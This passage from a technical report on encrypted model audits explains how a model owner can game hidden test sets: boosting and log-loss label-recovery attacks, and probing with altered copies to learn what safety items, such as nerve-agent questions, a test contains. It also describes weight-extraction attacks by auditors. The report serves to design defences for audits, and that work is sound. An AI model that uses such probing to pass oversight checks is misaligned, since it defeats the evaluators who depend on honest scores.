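Their remedy is to test on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The simplest way is for the owner to commit to the model first and the auditor to draw or write the test items afterwards. The owner then can't adapt the model to the items, so standard statistical bounds apply. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model that is right 90% of the time has at most a 0.7% chance of scoring 95% or more on 1,000 independent items.

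This order still helps when the auditor keeps its items secret. If the items existed before the commitment, a contractor or an earlier audit could have leaked them, and the auditor might never find out.

The parties also have to limit how many models the owner may submit. If the owner may submit 100, each tested on fresh items, the upper bound on the chance that at least one bad model passes rises from 0.7% to 67%.

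### Steps and evidence

An outside reviewer sees neither the weights nor the test items, so the parties have to leave other evidence at each step. The reviewer needs either proofs that anyone can verify or logs signed by both parties. A successful check of authenticated shares is not enough by itself, because an auditor who knows the key could fabricate the record.

| Step | Evidence for the reviewer |
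|---|---|
| 1. The parties agree on the protocol, metric, pass mark and number of attempts. | A signed and dated plan |
| 2. The owner commits to the weights and settings. | The commitment, with a timestamp from an outside service |
| 3. The auditor draws or writes the test items and commits to them. | A later timestamp, and a description of how the auditor obtained the items |
| 4. The owner enters the weights and proves that they match the commitment. | The proof, or a record of its verification signed by both parties |
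| 5. The parties run the model on every item and check for tampering before they accept a result. | Signed logs of all runs, including aborted ones, and the software version |
| 6. The auditor issues the result. | A certificate with the score, the number of items and the owner's commitment |
| 7. The auditor checks the deployed model at random. | The dates, the number of checks, the proofs and any failures |

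## What scores and metadata reveal about the hidden test items

Even if the cryptography works perfectly, the model owner can learn something about the test items from the scores it sees and from the run's metadata. How much it learns depends mainly on how many scores it gets for the same items.

### Counting the information

An exact score on $n$ items can take $n + 1$ values, from 0 to $n$. One released score therefore carries at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For 10,000 items, that is 13.3 bits, compared with at most one bit for a pass-or-fail result.

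A real score usually reveals less information, because the model's owner can roughly predict it. If the owner is sure that the model will get between 7,900 and 8,100 items right, the score has only 201 possible values and reveals at most 7.7 bits.

The correct answers to 10,000 four-option questions contain up to 20,000 bits of information, so no method can reliably recover them from fewer than about 1,500 scores. The text of the questions contains far more. A single score can't reveal a question, but it can confirm a guess about one.

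Information about the hidden items adds up across several releases on the same items, and across the parts of a detailed result. In the earlier fairness example with 4,000 and 3,600 applicants, the total number of errors reveals at most 12.9 bits, but separate error counts for the two groups reveal up to 23.8 bits.

An attacker that chooses its guesses well can come close to this limit. The naive way to recover $n$ yes-or-no answers is to change one guess at a time and see whether the score rises or falls, which takes about $n$ scores. Erdős and Rényi showed that a number proportional to $n/\log n$ is enough, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019).

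### The boosting attack

Entrants in machine-learning competitions can often submit many sets of answers and see the score of each. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how an entrant can raise its score on yes-or-no items without learning anything about the task:

1. It submits $k$ random sets of answers.
2. It discards every set that scores below one half.
3. For each item, it takes the majority answer among the remaining sets.

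Suppose the correct answers are 1 0 1 1 0. The random answer sets 1 1 1 0 0, 0 0 1 1 1 and 1 0 0 1 1 each get three of the five right. Taking the majority answer for each item gives 1 0 1 1 1, which gets four right.

With probability 2/3, the final accuracy is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} + c\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

for some constant $c$. Four times as many submissions double the gain, and four times as many items halve it. When Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, ran the attack on 1,000 items, the score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

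The gain appears only on the scored items. Blum and Hardt used 12,000 items and returned scores on 4,000 of them. On the other 8,000, the final answers were no better than chance.

More answer options slow the attack down. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) shows that with $m$ options, $n$ test items and a small number of submissions $k$, the largest possible gain is about $\sqrt{k/(mn)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from two options to four therefore doubles the number of submissions needed for the same gain. On ImageNet, with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, the best attack that Feldman and colleagues tried added about 3% after 5,000 submissions, even though it started from a good classifier and considered only the most likely classes.

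All of Acharya and Suresh's submissions can be fixed in advance, and only the final answers depend on the scores. An auditor therefore gains little protection by testing 100 variants of a model in one batch and releasing all the scores together.

### The log-loss attack

Log-loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over all items, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. An attacker can choose the model's probabilities so that each combination of correct answers produces a different score.

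For example, take two yes-or-no items, and let the attacker give "yes" a probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.6 on the second.

| Correct answers | Log-loss | Number right |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.308 | 2 |
| yes, no | 0.511 | 1 |
| no, yes | 1.407 | 1 |
| no, no | 1.609 | 0 |

A log-loss of 1.407 reveals both answers, whereas the number right doesn't distinguish the two middle rows.

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used this method in a real contest on the competition website Kaggle. The task was to sort 512 cervical scans into three classes. Whitehill probed four images per submission at first and six later, and gave each remaining image equal probabilities for the three classes. Six images have $3^6 = 729$ possible combinations of labels, and Whitehill searched through all of them to find the one that matched the score. With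 seven images, the scores would have been too close together to tell apart.

Whitehill recovered all 512 labels with fewer than 100 submissions and reached fourth place out of 848 without training a classifier. The entry fell to 225th in the final ranking, which included new images.

Later attacks need fewer scores. According to *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021), an attacker who knows an upper bound on the added noise can recover every label from a single score for many common loss functions. The counting limit still applies, so the score must have enough digits to encode all the labels. An auditor should therefore never release a log-loss to many decimal places.

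AUC, which depends on how the model ranks the items, also leaks labels. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) gives an example with four items and confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. An AUC of 0.75 is possible only if the first and third items are positive and the others negative. On larger sets, too many labelings give the same AUC for one score to determine every label.

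### When the inputs are hidden too

In these attacks, the entrant usually has the test inputs and submits a label for each. In a two-party audit, the owner supplies the model itself instead of labels and never sees the test inputs. Kaggle's "code competitions" are similar. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* explains that entrants submit code, which Kaggle runs on test data it has held back.

Hiding the inputs doesn't prevent score inflation. Acharya and Suresh give a version of their attack for this case. The attacker assigns every possible input at random to one of several blocks, for example by hashing it. One function answers "1" on the first three blocks and "2" everywhere else, and the next answers "1" on the first four. The difference between their scores shows whether "1" or "2" is more often right in the fourth block. The attacker then combines the better answer for each block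 into a final function that does well on the hidden items, without learning what any of them are.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tested a related attack on four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule that sent some prompts to one good model and the rest to another. A final rule combined the successful ones. When developers saw a total score only if it set a new record, the final rule ranked first on the reused items but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When they saw scores for each task, this happened in 95.2% of trials.

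These attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and secure inference is far too slow for that many. On a 100 Mbps connection, BumbleBee takes six days to process 1,000 short prompts, so 2,048 runs of a test that size would take more than 33 years.

A model's owner can learn what the hidden items are about from just two scores. Suppose its model gets 8,000 of 10,000 hidden items right. The owner then submits a copy altered to give an invalid answer whenever a prompt mentions, say, nerve agents. If the copy gets 7,940 right, then 60 of the items that the original answered correctly mention nerve agents. If the original is also about 80% accurate on that subject, the test set contains about 75 such items.

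This example is an inference, not a reported attack on an audit, but it uses the same subtraction as Acharya and Suresh's method, with a meaningful property in place of a random block. Similar probing has been reported in competitions. *Kaggle hacking* (Towards Data Science, 2022) describes using a submission to test a simple hypothesis about a confidential dataset. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) warns that entrants can infer characteristics of hidden tasks from how their scores change when they alter a submission.

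The owner can narrow the property down to a single question. If the score drops from 8,000 to 7,999 when the copy fails on one specific question, that question is in the test set. If the auditor took its items from a pool of a million known questions, the owner could find one of them in about 20 further runs by halving the pool each time.

In practice the counts would be less exact. Fine-tuning a copy to fail on one subject also changes some of its other answers. If the protocol accepts only the four answer options, some of the copy's changed answers will be right, so the 60 will be a net figure.

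Malicious security doesn't help here, since the owner follows the protocol and uses only the agreed output.

### What the run reveals without a score

The owner takes part in every secure run and sees its size and timing. In the simplest set-up, the parties run each prompt at its actual length, so the owner learns that length. For 1,000 prompts of 1 to 128 tokens, the lengths can reveal up to 7,000 bits, compared with 10 for the exact score. If the items come from a known collection, the owner could identify many of them by comparing lengths.

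The following risks and remedies likewise follow from how the protocols work, not from published attacks.

| What the owner sees | What it may reveal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | which known benchmark the auditor is using | dummy items that don't count towards the score |
| Prompt length | the type of question, or the exact item | padding |
| Answer length | whether the model refused, or reasoned at length | the same number of output tokens for every item |
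| Timing | how long an adaptive auditor needed to write the next question | messages on a fixed schedule |
| Aborted runs | a secret bit, if the abort depended on it | one check for the whole run, and a limit on restarts |

If the auditor's software checks each item separately and aborts at the first error, the owner also learns which item caused it. Authenticated shares allow a single check at the end, which reveals only that something failed.

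Padding doesn't affect the score if the model ignores the extra tokens. The parties can confirm this on public items. But doubling a prompt's length more than doubles the computation.

Padding each prompt to 32, 64 or 128 tokens adds less overhead. For 1,000 prompts in random order, the lengths can reveal up to 1,585 bits. If the auditor sorts the prompts by length first, which adds no overhead, the owner learns only how many there are of each length, which is at most 19 bits. The auditor should also shuffle the prompts within each length so that their order reveals nothing else.

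Padding the answers is much harder to afford when each token takes minutes, which is another reason to prefer multiple-choice questions.

### Withholding or rounding the score

The defences below make an audit less accurate in different ways, so it helps to compare the error they add with the error the audit already has. If a model gets 80% on 10,000 independent items, the margin of error from sampling is about 0.8 percentage points at 95% confidence.

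The simplest defence is to send the score only to the auditor. The score stays just as accurate, and the owner learns nothing from it unless the auditor acts on it. But most audits lead to a public decision, which gives the owner up to one bit of information per attempt.

Small amounts of information add up quickly when the attacker chooses the queries. Zheng describes a leaderboard that shows exact ranks but no scores. An entrant with two accounts changes one answer at a time, alternating between the accounts, and watches which one ranks higher. After about as many submissions as there are items, the entrant has every answer right.

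Rounding has a similar weakness. Rounded to a whole percentage, 7,960 and 8,000 correct answers both give 80%, but 7,940 gives 79%. The owner can also deliberately spoil some answers to move its score close to a rounding boundary. With 7,950 correct answers, the score still rounds up to 80%, but one more wrong answer lowers it to 79%.

Rounding scores to whole percentages is worth doing because it adds an error of at most half a point, but it only slows down an owner with many attempts. Very fine rounding, such as Kaggle's to 0.001 points, is useless. Blum and Hardt show that their attack works whenever the rounding step is below about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items.

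*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) suggests randomly falsifying some of the correct answers before scoring, so that an attacker can't be sure any answer it recovers is right. If the auditor flips 10% of yes-or-no answers, a model with 80% accuracy would score about 74%. Readers can correct for this on average if the auditor publishes the flipping rate, but the corrected score has a margin of error about 37% wider, so the audit needs almost twice as many items for the same precision. The method hides individual answers but does little to stop an owner from counting items with a given property.

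### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own defence, the Ladder, reports an entrant's new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a fixed margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. It also rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin. The boosting attack then gets very little feedback, because random changes rarely raise the score by that much.

The Ladder's error grows only with the cube root of $\log(kn)/n$, so even thousands of submissions add little error. However, its results are coarse. Zheng estimates that a precision of 10 percentage points requires about 1,000 items and a precision of 1 point about a million. By the same rule, 10,000 items give steps of nearly 5 points.

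With such steps, the nerve-agent probe fails. If the owner submits the altered copy second, its score doesn't beat the previous best, so the Ladder repeats 80%. If the owner submits the copy first, the original's 0.6-point improvement is too small for the Ladder to report.

Blum and Hardt also propose a version that uses a statistical test to set its own margin. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's method. Zheng found a way to attack this version by swapping two answers at a time. The attack works because the margin shrinks when two submissions are nearly identical, as a model and its altered copy are. In the nerve-agent example, the margin would be only about 8 items, so an owner that submitted the copy first would see the difference of 60. An audit should therefore use a fixed margin.

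The Ladder also assumes that each entrant has one account. Zheng shows that the guarantee weakens as the number of accounts grows, and an entrant who uses a new account for every submission gets at least as much feedback as on an ordinary leaderboard. In an audit, the extra accounts could belong to subsidiaries or partner companies that submit versions of the same model.

An audit that reports results for several groups or tasks has a further problem because a model can set a new record in one without improving the total. Allouah and Duchi adapt the Ladder to several criteria and find that the number of test items needed can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. In their tests, wider margins reduced false winners but also hid real improvements.

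The Ladder tracks the best model so far, but an auditor also needs to know if an update has made a model worse. The auditor should therefore receive the exact score and apply the Ladder only to the scores it reports to the owner.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one item can affect the published result. With parameter $\varepsilon$, replacing one item can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. Replacing an item changes the number of correct answers by at most one, so the auditor can meet this limit by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$ to that number.

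For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the scale is 10 items and the factor is about 1.1. The noise stays within 30 items (0.3 percentage points on a test set of 10,000) 95% of the time. It widens the margin of error from sampling by only about 6%.

This noise makes it very hard to tell whether one specific question is in the test set, but it doesn't hide the 60 items about nerve agents. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of 20 items, so a drop of 60 still stands out. To protect a group of 60 items as well as this noise protects one, the auditor would need 60 times as much noise, up to 18 percentage points either way, which would make the score useless.

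Repeated releases weaken the protection because their $\varepsilon$ values add up. If the owner enters the same model 100 times and gets fresh noise each time, the average of the noisy scores has a standard deviation of only 1.4 items. The auditor should therefore store the first noisy score and return it whenever the owner enters that model again.

Noise is more effective against score inflation. Feldman and colleagues report that it reduces the worst-case gain from about $\sqrt{k/n}$ to $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of test items. For 100 submissions on 10,000 items, that is a reduction from 10 percentage points to about 3, ignoring constant factors.

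If the auditor receives the exact score, it can add the noise itself. If the protocol sends a score directly to the owner, the parties must generate the noise inside the secure computation, because an owner that knows the noise can subtract it.

### One model and few releases

The best protection against probing is to test only one committed model on each hidden test set, so that the model's owner has no second score to subtract. This doesn't make the model's score less accurate, but it makes comparisons between models less reliable because each is tested on different items.

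Suppose two models both score about 80% on the same 10,000 items, and on 500 of them one model is right and the other is wrong. The margin of error for the difference between their scores is then about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points if each model gets a separate set of 10,000 items. Using separate sets also means the auditor has to write new items for every model, which may be the largest expense for questions that need experts.

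If the auditor has to reuse items, it should limit the total number of releases. Kaggle's limit of five submissions a day still let Whitehill recover every label before the deadline. The limit for each test set should cover all owners combined, because owners can pool their scores. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the ARC-AGI organisers disclosed about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles between 2020 and 2024, and consider the cumulative leak a substantial risk.

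Evidence from ordinary competitions is more reassuring. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting from repeated scoring. But most of those entrants were trying to solve the task, and an auditor has to plan for an owner that probes deliberately. One team used probing to reach first place among 4,500 on the public leaderboard of an earthquake-prediction contest, according to its own account in *How to LB probe on Kaggle* (Towards Data Science).

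Kaggle protects against such teams by splitting the test set. As *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) explains, one part provides the scores during a contest, and entrants see their results on the other part only at the end. An auditor could likewise use 8,000 items for feedback while the owner improves its model and keep 2,000 for one final test. The final score would then have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 if all 10,000 items were used.

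## What the auditor can learn about the model

An auditor can work backwards from the protocol's answers to learn about the model, and could do so even if an ideal trusted party ran the computation. It can also exploit a weakness in the protocol to learn more than those answers. Either method can lead to model extraction, the recovery of a model's weights or behaviour.

Hidden inputs make extraction harder to notice, because the owner can't check that the test items are genuine. The auditor could enter numbers chosen to expose the weights, or repeat one prompt thousands of times, and the owner would see only random-looking messages.

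### Extraction from permitted answers

Linear models are the easiest to extract. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that gets encrypted risk scores from a diagnostic lab's secret model. The model multiplies four biomarkers by weights and adds a constant, so the hospital can work out the four weights and the constant from five queries.

Suppose the weights are 2, −1, 4 and 3, and the constant is 10. If the hospital enters four zeros, it gets 10. If it then changes the first biomarker to 1, it gets 12, so the first weight is 2. Three more queries give the other weights. Encryption doesn't prevent this because the hospital is entitled to all five scores.

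The auditor can learn almost as much from probabilities as from raw scores (logits). In the earlier softmax example, scores of 2 and 0 became probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The auditor can recover the difference between the scores by computing ln(0.88/0.12), which is about 2, but not the scores themselves.

A label shows only which score is highest, so the auditor has to adjust an input gradually until the label changes. In their overview of earlier attacks, Chen and Fan report that this takes 20 to 50 queries per parameter for single-layer models. A linear credit model with 47 parameters would need 47 queries if the auditor sees scores and about 940 to 2,350 if it sees only labels. An audit with a few thousand items could extract such a model either way, although labels alone wouldn't reveal the overall scale of the weights, which doesn't affect them.

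Neural networks are much harder to extract. In a network with ReLU, each hidden unit puts a bend in the output. For example, ReLU(2x − 6) stays at 0 until x = 3 and then rises by 2 for each unit of x, so the position of the bend and the slope after it reveal the weight, 2, and the bias, −6. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) developed an attack that uses these bends and concluded that outputs can reveal weights, contrary to the assumption made in secure inference.

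That conclusion is correct in principle, but the attack has had limited practical use. According to Chen and Fan, it needs about 200 queries per parameter on networks of at most four layers. At that rate, 10,000 queries would reveal about 50 weights. Carlini and colleagues say that returning only labels, or adding noise, easily defeats their attack.

Noise is a poor choice for an audit, however, because it can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. The audit would then measure the noisy model instead of the deployed one. Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026) add noise in *RobPI* to stop clients from using scores to find inputs that fool a classifier. They warn that a client can average away zero-mean noise by repeating a query.

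### Language-model outputs

The last layer of a language model turns a short list of hidden numbers into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The logits therefore follow a pattern that reveals information about that layer.

Suppose a toy model has two hidden numbers and three tokens, and three prompts give the logits (3, 5, 8), (7, 1, 8) and (0, 2, 2). The third logit is always the sum of the first two. From this, the auditor can conclude that the model has two hidden numbers and can learn how the last layer's weights for the three tokens are related. The auditor can't determine the weights themselves, because different hidden numbers with different weights could give the same logits.

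In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this property to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. As in the toy example, they recovered the weights only up to an unknown change of coordinates.

A benchmark-sized audit can be large enough for this attack if the protocol releases every logit. GPT-2 small has a hidden size of 768, so about 768 sufficiently varied prompts would be enough. Llama-3-8B has a hidden size of 4,096, so 1,000 one-token answers would be too few, but 41 answers of 100 tokens each could be enough. The attack doesn't recover the layers below the output layer.

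If the auditor sees only the chosen option, it learns far less. A thousand answers to four-option questions contain at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, which is too little for any attack to reconstruct BERT-base's 440 MB of weights.

Copying a model's behaviour takes fewer queries than recovering its weights. Chen and Fan list attacks that train an imitation on labels alone, using far fewer than one query per parameter. But an owner that sells access to its model already faces this risk from every customer, and a one-off audit of 10,000 items adds little.

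### Turning the network into equations

In hybrid protocols such as Gazelle, Delphi and Cheetah, the auditor holds a share of every hidden value before and after each ReLU. If the auditor adds 5 to its share, the hidden value rises by 5. The owner can't detect this because the shares look random.

*Muse* (2021), by Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, describes how a client that receives the logits can extract the model by cancelling its ReLUs, which reduces the network to a set of linear equations. The client adds a large number before a ReLU and subtracts the same number afterwards. For example, ReLU(−4) is 0, but ReLU(−4 + 1,000) − 1,000 is −4.

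The last layer shows why this takes so few queries. If the client adds 1 to one of the layer's inputs, each class's logit changes by the weight that connects it to that input. One query therefore reveals one weight per class. For networks of up to ten layers, Chen and Fan give Muse's rate as $1/n_c$ queries per parameter, where $n_c$ is the number of classes. At that rate, extracting a million weights from a ten-class network would take about 100,000 queries.

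SEEK, Chen and Fan's own attack, needs only labels. For example, the client might want to find a weight of 2 in a layer whose bias, the constant it adds, is −6.

1. The client adds large negative numbers before the previous ReLUs, so that they all output 0. It then adds 1 to the output that the weight multiplies. The layer's hidden result is now 2 − 6 = −4.
2. It shifts the values near the end of the network until two classes tie. To confirm the tie, it raises each class's score slightly in turn and checks that the label follows.
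3. It adds a positive number to the hidden −4. Up to 4, the ReLU still outputs 0 and the tie holds. Above 4, the tie breaks. By repeatedly halving the range, the client finds this boundary and learns that the hidden value is −4.
4. It repeats the procedure without the 1 and finds −6. The difference between the two results is the weight, 2.

Chen and Fan tested SEEK on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. Extraction took an average of 45.8 queries per parameter, and the average error in the weights was about 0.004%. A network's depth doesn't reduce the accuracy of extraction, because the client can extract each layer independently.

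At that rate, extracting the whole model would take about 536 million queries, or 170 years at ten seconds each on a single connection. An audit with 10,000 queries could recover only about 220 weights. If the protocol released the scores for all 1,000 classes, the same number of queries could recover up to 10 million weights at Muse's rate, although Muse tested only shallower networks. An owner that uses a semi-honest protocol should therefore release no more than the labels.

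Fully homomorphic systems avoid this problem because the auditor never holds a share of an intermediate value that it could alter. Xue and colleagues point out that such non-interactive inference is safer against layer-by-layer extraction.

### Making the auditor's inputs tamper-proof

The usual defence is authenticated shares, which include a second copy of every hidden value, multiplied by a secret key. This time the owner holds the key, so an auditor that alters a share almost certainly fails the final check. The owner withholds its share of the result until the check passes.

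At first, this protection had a very high overhead. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that Muse's defence has at least 15 times the overhead of Delphi. Nearly all of Muse's traffic came from the nonlinear layers. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more efficient garbled-circuit method for those layers, which made the whole protocol at least four times faster. SIMC 2.0 is 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than SIMC.

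*CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) replaces the garbled circuits with function secret sharing. The table shows the sum of its offline and online figures for one image.

| Network | System | Total time (s) | Total traffic (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | SIMC | 12.5 | 440 |
| MNIST, 2 layers | CRISP | 6.1 | 54 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | SIMC | 67.3 | 6,307 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | CRISP | 38.8 | 214 |

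An audit of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images would take about 11 hours with CRISP and 19 hours with SIMC. But CRISP's offline figures probably assume that a trusted dealer supplies the keys. Without a dealer, the two parties would have to generate the keys with a maliciously secure protocol, which would take longer.

CRISP's arithmetic also weakens the check. Suppose the parties work modulo 8 and the auditor adds 4 to a hidden value. If the key is even, 4 times the key is a multiple of 8, so the authenticated copy needs no change and the auditor escapes detection. Adding $s$ extra bits to the numbers reduces the chance of successful cheating to $2^{-s}$. Fang and colleagues ran their tests with 32-bit numbers, so their figures may not include these extra bits.

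They also warn that later optimisations can break a secure protocol. SIMC's security proof covers only the basic version. If someone combined SIMC with garbled circuits that can be reused for several inputs, the auditor could learn the values entering and leaving each nonlinear layer and use them to calculate the weights.

All these systems assume that the owner follows the protocol, so they don't protect the auditor from a malicious owner. If neither side trusts the other, they need a protocol that withstands cheating by both. But these systems were designed for services with thousands of unknown clients, while an audit may involve a single named auditor who has a reputation to lose and can sign a contract. Many owners could therefore reasonably accept a semi-honest auditor with a limited number of queries.

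### Why shuffling didn't protect the weights

Some systems for language models show the client the hidden values that enter each nonlinear function, so the client can compute GELU or softmax without encryption. This makes inference tens of times faster, but it also lets the client see the inputs and outputs of the linear layers, from which it could solve for the weights. To prevent this, the owner shuffles each list of values before revealing it. A list of 100 values has about $10^{157}$ possible orders, so the designers considered shuffling safe.

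Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, showed that the client can enter the same prompt repeatedly and put the shuffled hidden values from each run in the same order, without guessing the order. The values differ slightly between runs because the protocol's truncation adds tiny random errors, but the client can still match them by closeness. For example, if one run gives 0.7500, −0.2000 and 0.3100, and the next gives 0.3101, 0.7499 and −0.2001, the client can match 0.7500 with 0.7499 and so on.

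After enough runs, the auditor has enough equations to calculate the weights. Their rows and columns are still in an unknown order, but this doesn't matter if the order is consistent between layers, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the model's output unchanged.

Li and colleagues extracted two small language models, Pythia-70m with 32,768 queries and GPT-2 with about 49,000. They estimate that the queries would cost about a dollar, but the estimate uses the price of unencrypted inference. The next table shows each model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better.

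| Version | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Extracted | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Extracted, then fine-tuned | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The raw copies were considerably worse than the originals, but at most six minutes of fine-tuning closed almost the entire gap. Accuracy falls as models get larger, and Li and colleagues didn't test the attack on a large one. But the number of queries grows only in proportion to the width of the widest layer, so the attack may still be feasible on larger models.

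The client follows the protocol throughout this attack, so the shuffled systems fail even against a semi-honest party. No simulator could produce the messages the client receives from the client's input and output alone, because the revealed values depend on the weights even when shuffled. The designers had shown only that guessing the order was impractical.

### What the protocol shows by design

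Most interactive protocols assume that both parties know the model's architecture, and hiding it would be difficult. As Fang and colleagues explain, the client can tell a linear step from a garbled circuit, so it always knows which layer the parties are processing.

The last column below is a judgement based on how sensitive each detail is, not on statements by model owners.

| What the auditor sees | Why | Would an owner accept it? |
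|---|---|---|
| Type and order of layers | the parties carry out each step together | easily for a published design, reluctantly for a secret one |
| Layer sizes | the auditor holds a share of each value | as above, though padding can hide the exact sizes |
| Number format and approximations | both parties use them on their shares | usually, unless they were fitted to private data |
| Computing time in a homomorphic system | the auditor waits for the answer | usually, and a fixed response time would hide it |

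Padding adds a lot of computation for a language model. If an owner disguised a width of 4,096 as 8,192, it would quadruple the computation needed to multiply by square weight matrices.

Owners of frontier models are the most likely to refuse. A non-interactive homomorphic system reveals less but is too slow for most models of that size. An owner could also accept an auditor that is bound by a confidentiality agreement and doesn't build models.

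### An aggregate score or individual answers

The safest output is a single aggregate score. For 10,000 four-option questions, it gives the auditor at most 13.3 bits of information, compared with up to 20,000 for the individual answers. It also makes attacks such as SEEK impractical, because the auditor gets one observation from the whole run instead of one per item. It doesn't stop shuffled activations from exposing the weights, because that happens before the parties calculate any score.

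The owner still has to limit the number of scores. An auditor could give every item except one an impossible correct answer, such as option 5 of 4. The score would then show whether the model chose a particular option on the remaining item.

The auditor can't examine the model's mistakes. If a model scores 80%, the auditor can't tell whether the other 20% are real errors, refusals, overflows in the fixed-point arithmetic or mistakes in the auditor's own answer key. It also can't tell whether the errors are harmless or dangerous.

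A compromise is to release the score and then open a small random sample of answers. If the parties keep their shares of the answers, the owner can send its shares for the selected items without running the model again. The owner learns the items' positions but not their contents. With 80% accuracy, a sample of 250 answers would contain about 50 mistakes for the auditor to inspect and would reveal at most 500 bits about the model. The shares should be authenticated so that the owner can't change an answer while opening it.

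## What a full benchmark audit costs

The time for an encrypted audit of a language model depends on the number of items $n$, the answer tokens per item $k$, the time per token $t$ and the number of machine pairs $m$ that work in parallel, each with one machine for the auditor and one for the owner:

$$T = \frac{n\,k\,t}{m} + T_{\text{prep}} + T_{\text{score}}.$$

$T_{\text{prep}}$ covers any offline work that the published time per token excludes, such as delivering keys from a dealer. $T_{\text{score}}$ hardly matters for multiple choice, because marking 10,000 four-option questions takes only about 20 MB of traffic.

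Network bandwidth sets a separate minimum time. If each token needs $c$ bytes of traffic and all the pairs share a connection that carries $B$ bytes per second, the audit takes at least $nkc/B$ seconds.

The first answer token takes longer than later ones because the parties have to run the whole prompt through the model to get it. When answers are one token long, $t$ is the time to process the whole prompt, so a published figure is useful only if we know the prompt length.

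### Ten thousand one-token answers

Suppose an audit has 10,000 multiple-choice questions, and the parties use one pair of machines to test a model with 7 billion parameters.

Das and colleagues list BumbleBee at 832 seconds and 5.6 GB per token, which means the audit would take 96 days and 56 TB of traffic. Lu and colleagues measured 7.96 minutes and 6.27 GB per token, which means 55 days and 63 TB. The lower time is the better starting point because its test conditions are known: two cloud machines with 64 virtual processors each, a 1 Gbps connection and a prompt of only 8 tokens.

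SIGMA, which relies on a dealer, is much faster. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) reports 23 seconds and 12 GB for a 128-token prompt on Llama2-7B, using one graphics processor per machine. At that speed, the audit would take 64 hours. A similar model takes 0.37 seconds per prompt without encryption, so the same audit would take about an hour.

But the 64 hours don't include the dealer's work. Das and colleagues put SIGMA's keys at 255 GB per query for a model of this size. Each key works only once, so 10,000 questions need about 2.5 PB of keys. The test machines had 1 TB of memory each, enough for the keys of three or four queries, so new keys would have to keep arriving throughout the audit. Sending 255 GB over the 9.4 Gbps connection used in the tests takes 3.6 minutes, about nine times as long as the online run. The audit would take at least 25 days unless the dealer had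 a faster connection.

The same thing happens with smaller models. SIGMA's online phase takes 1.7 seconds on BERT-base, but Lu and colleagues estimate a total of about 4 minutes when the keys are delivered over a 1 Gbps connection, compared with 2.55 minutes for their own system, BumbleBee. They based this estimate for a rival system on its published figures, but the size of the keys makes it plausible.

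### Prompts of several hundred tokens

A benchmark question with its answer options and a few worked examples can easily be several hundred tokens long. *Nimbus* describes the 128 tokens in its tests as a "mild average", and BumbleBee's 8-token prompt is shorter than most questions.

On GPT-2, BumbleBee took 1.48 minutes and 2.77 GB of traffic for 64 tokens, and 3.06 minutes and 6.61 GB for 128. Doubling the prompt length slightly more than doubled the time and multiplied the traffic by 2.4. If the time for LLaMA-7B also grew in proportion to length, a 400-token prompt would take 50 times as long as an 8-token one, or 6.6 hours. At that rate, one pair of machines would need 7.6 years for the audit.

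That estimate is probably too high, because very short prompts use the encryption inefficiently. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the time for a secure decoding step hardly changes with input length. As a rough check, in BumbleBee's measurements, multiplying by the model's weights took 58 seconds for GPT-2 with 128 tokens and 316 seconds for LLaMA-7B with 8. The longer prompt took about a third less time per weight and per token. If the whole run became more efficient by that much, the audit would take about five years.

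For SIGMA, going from 128 to 400 tokens multiplies most of the work by about 3 and the number of attention scores by about 10. Softmax, which processes those scores, took only 1.3 of the 23 seconds at 128 tokens, so a 400-token prompt should take about 80 seconds.

| System | Prompt length | Time per item | 10,000 items, one pair | Traffic between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee, published | 8 | 8 min | 55 days | 63 TB |
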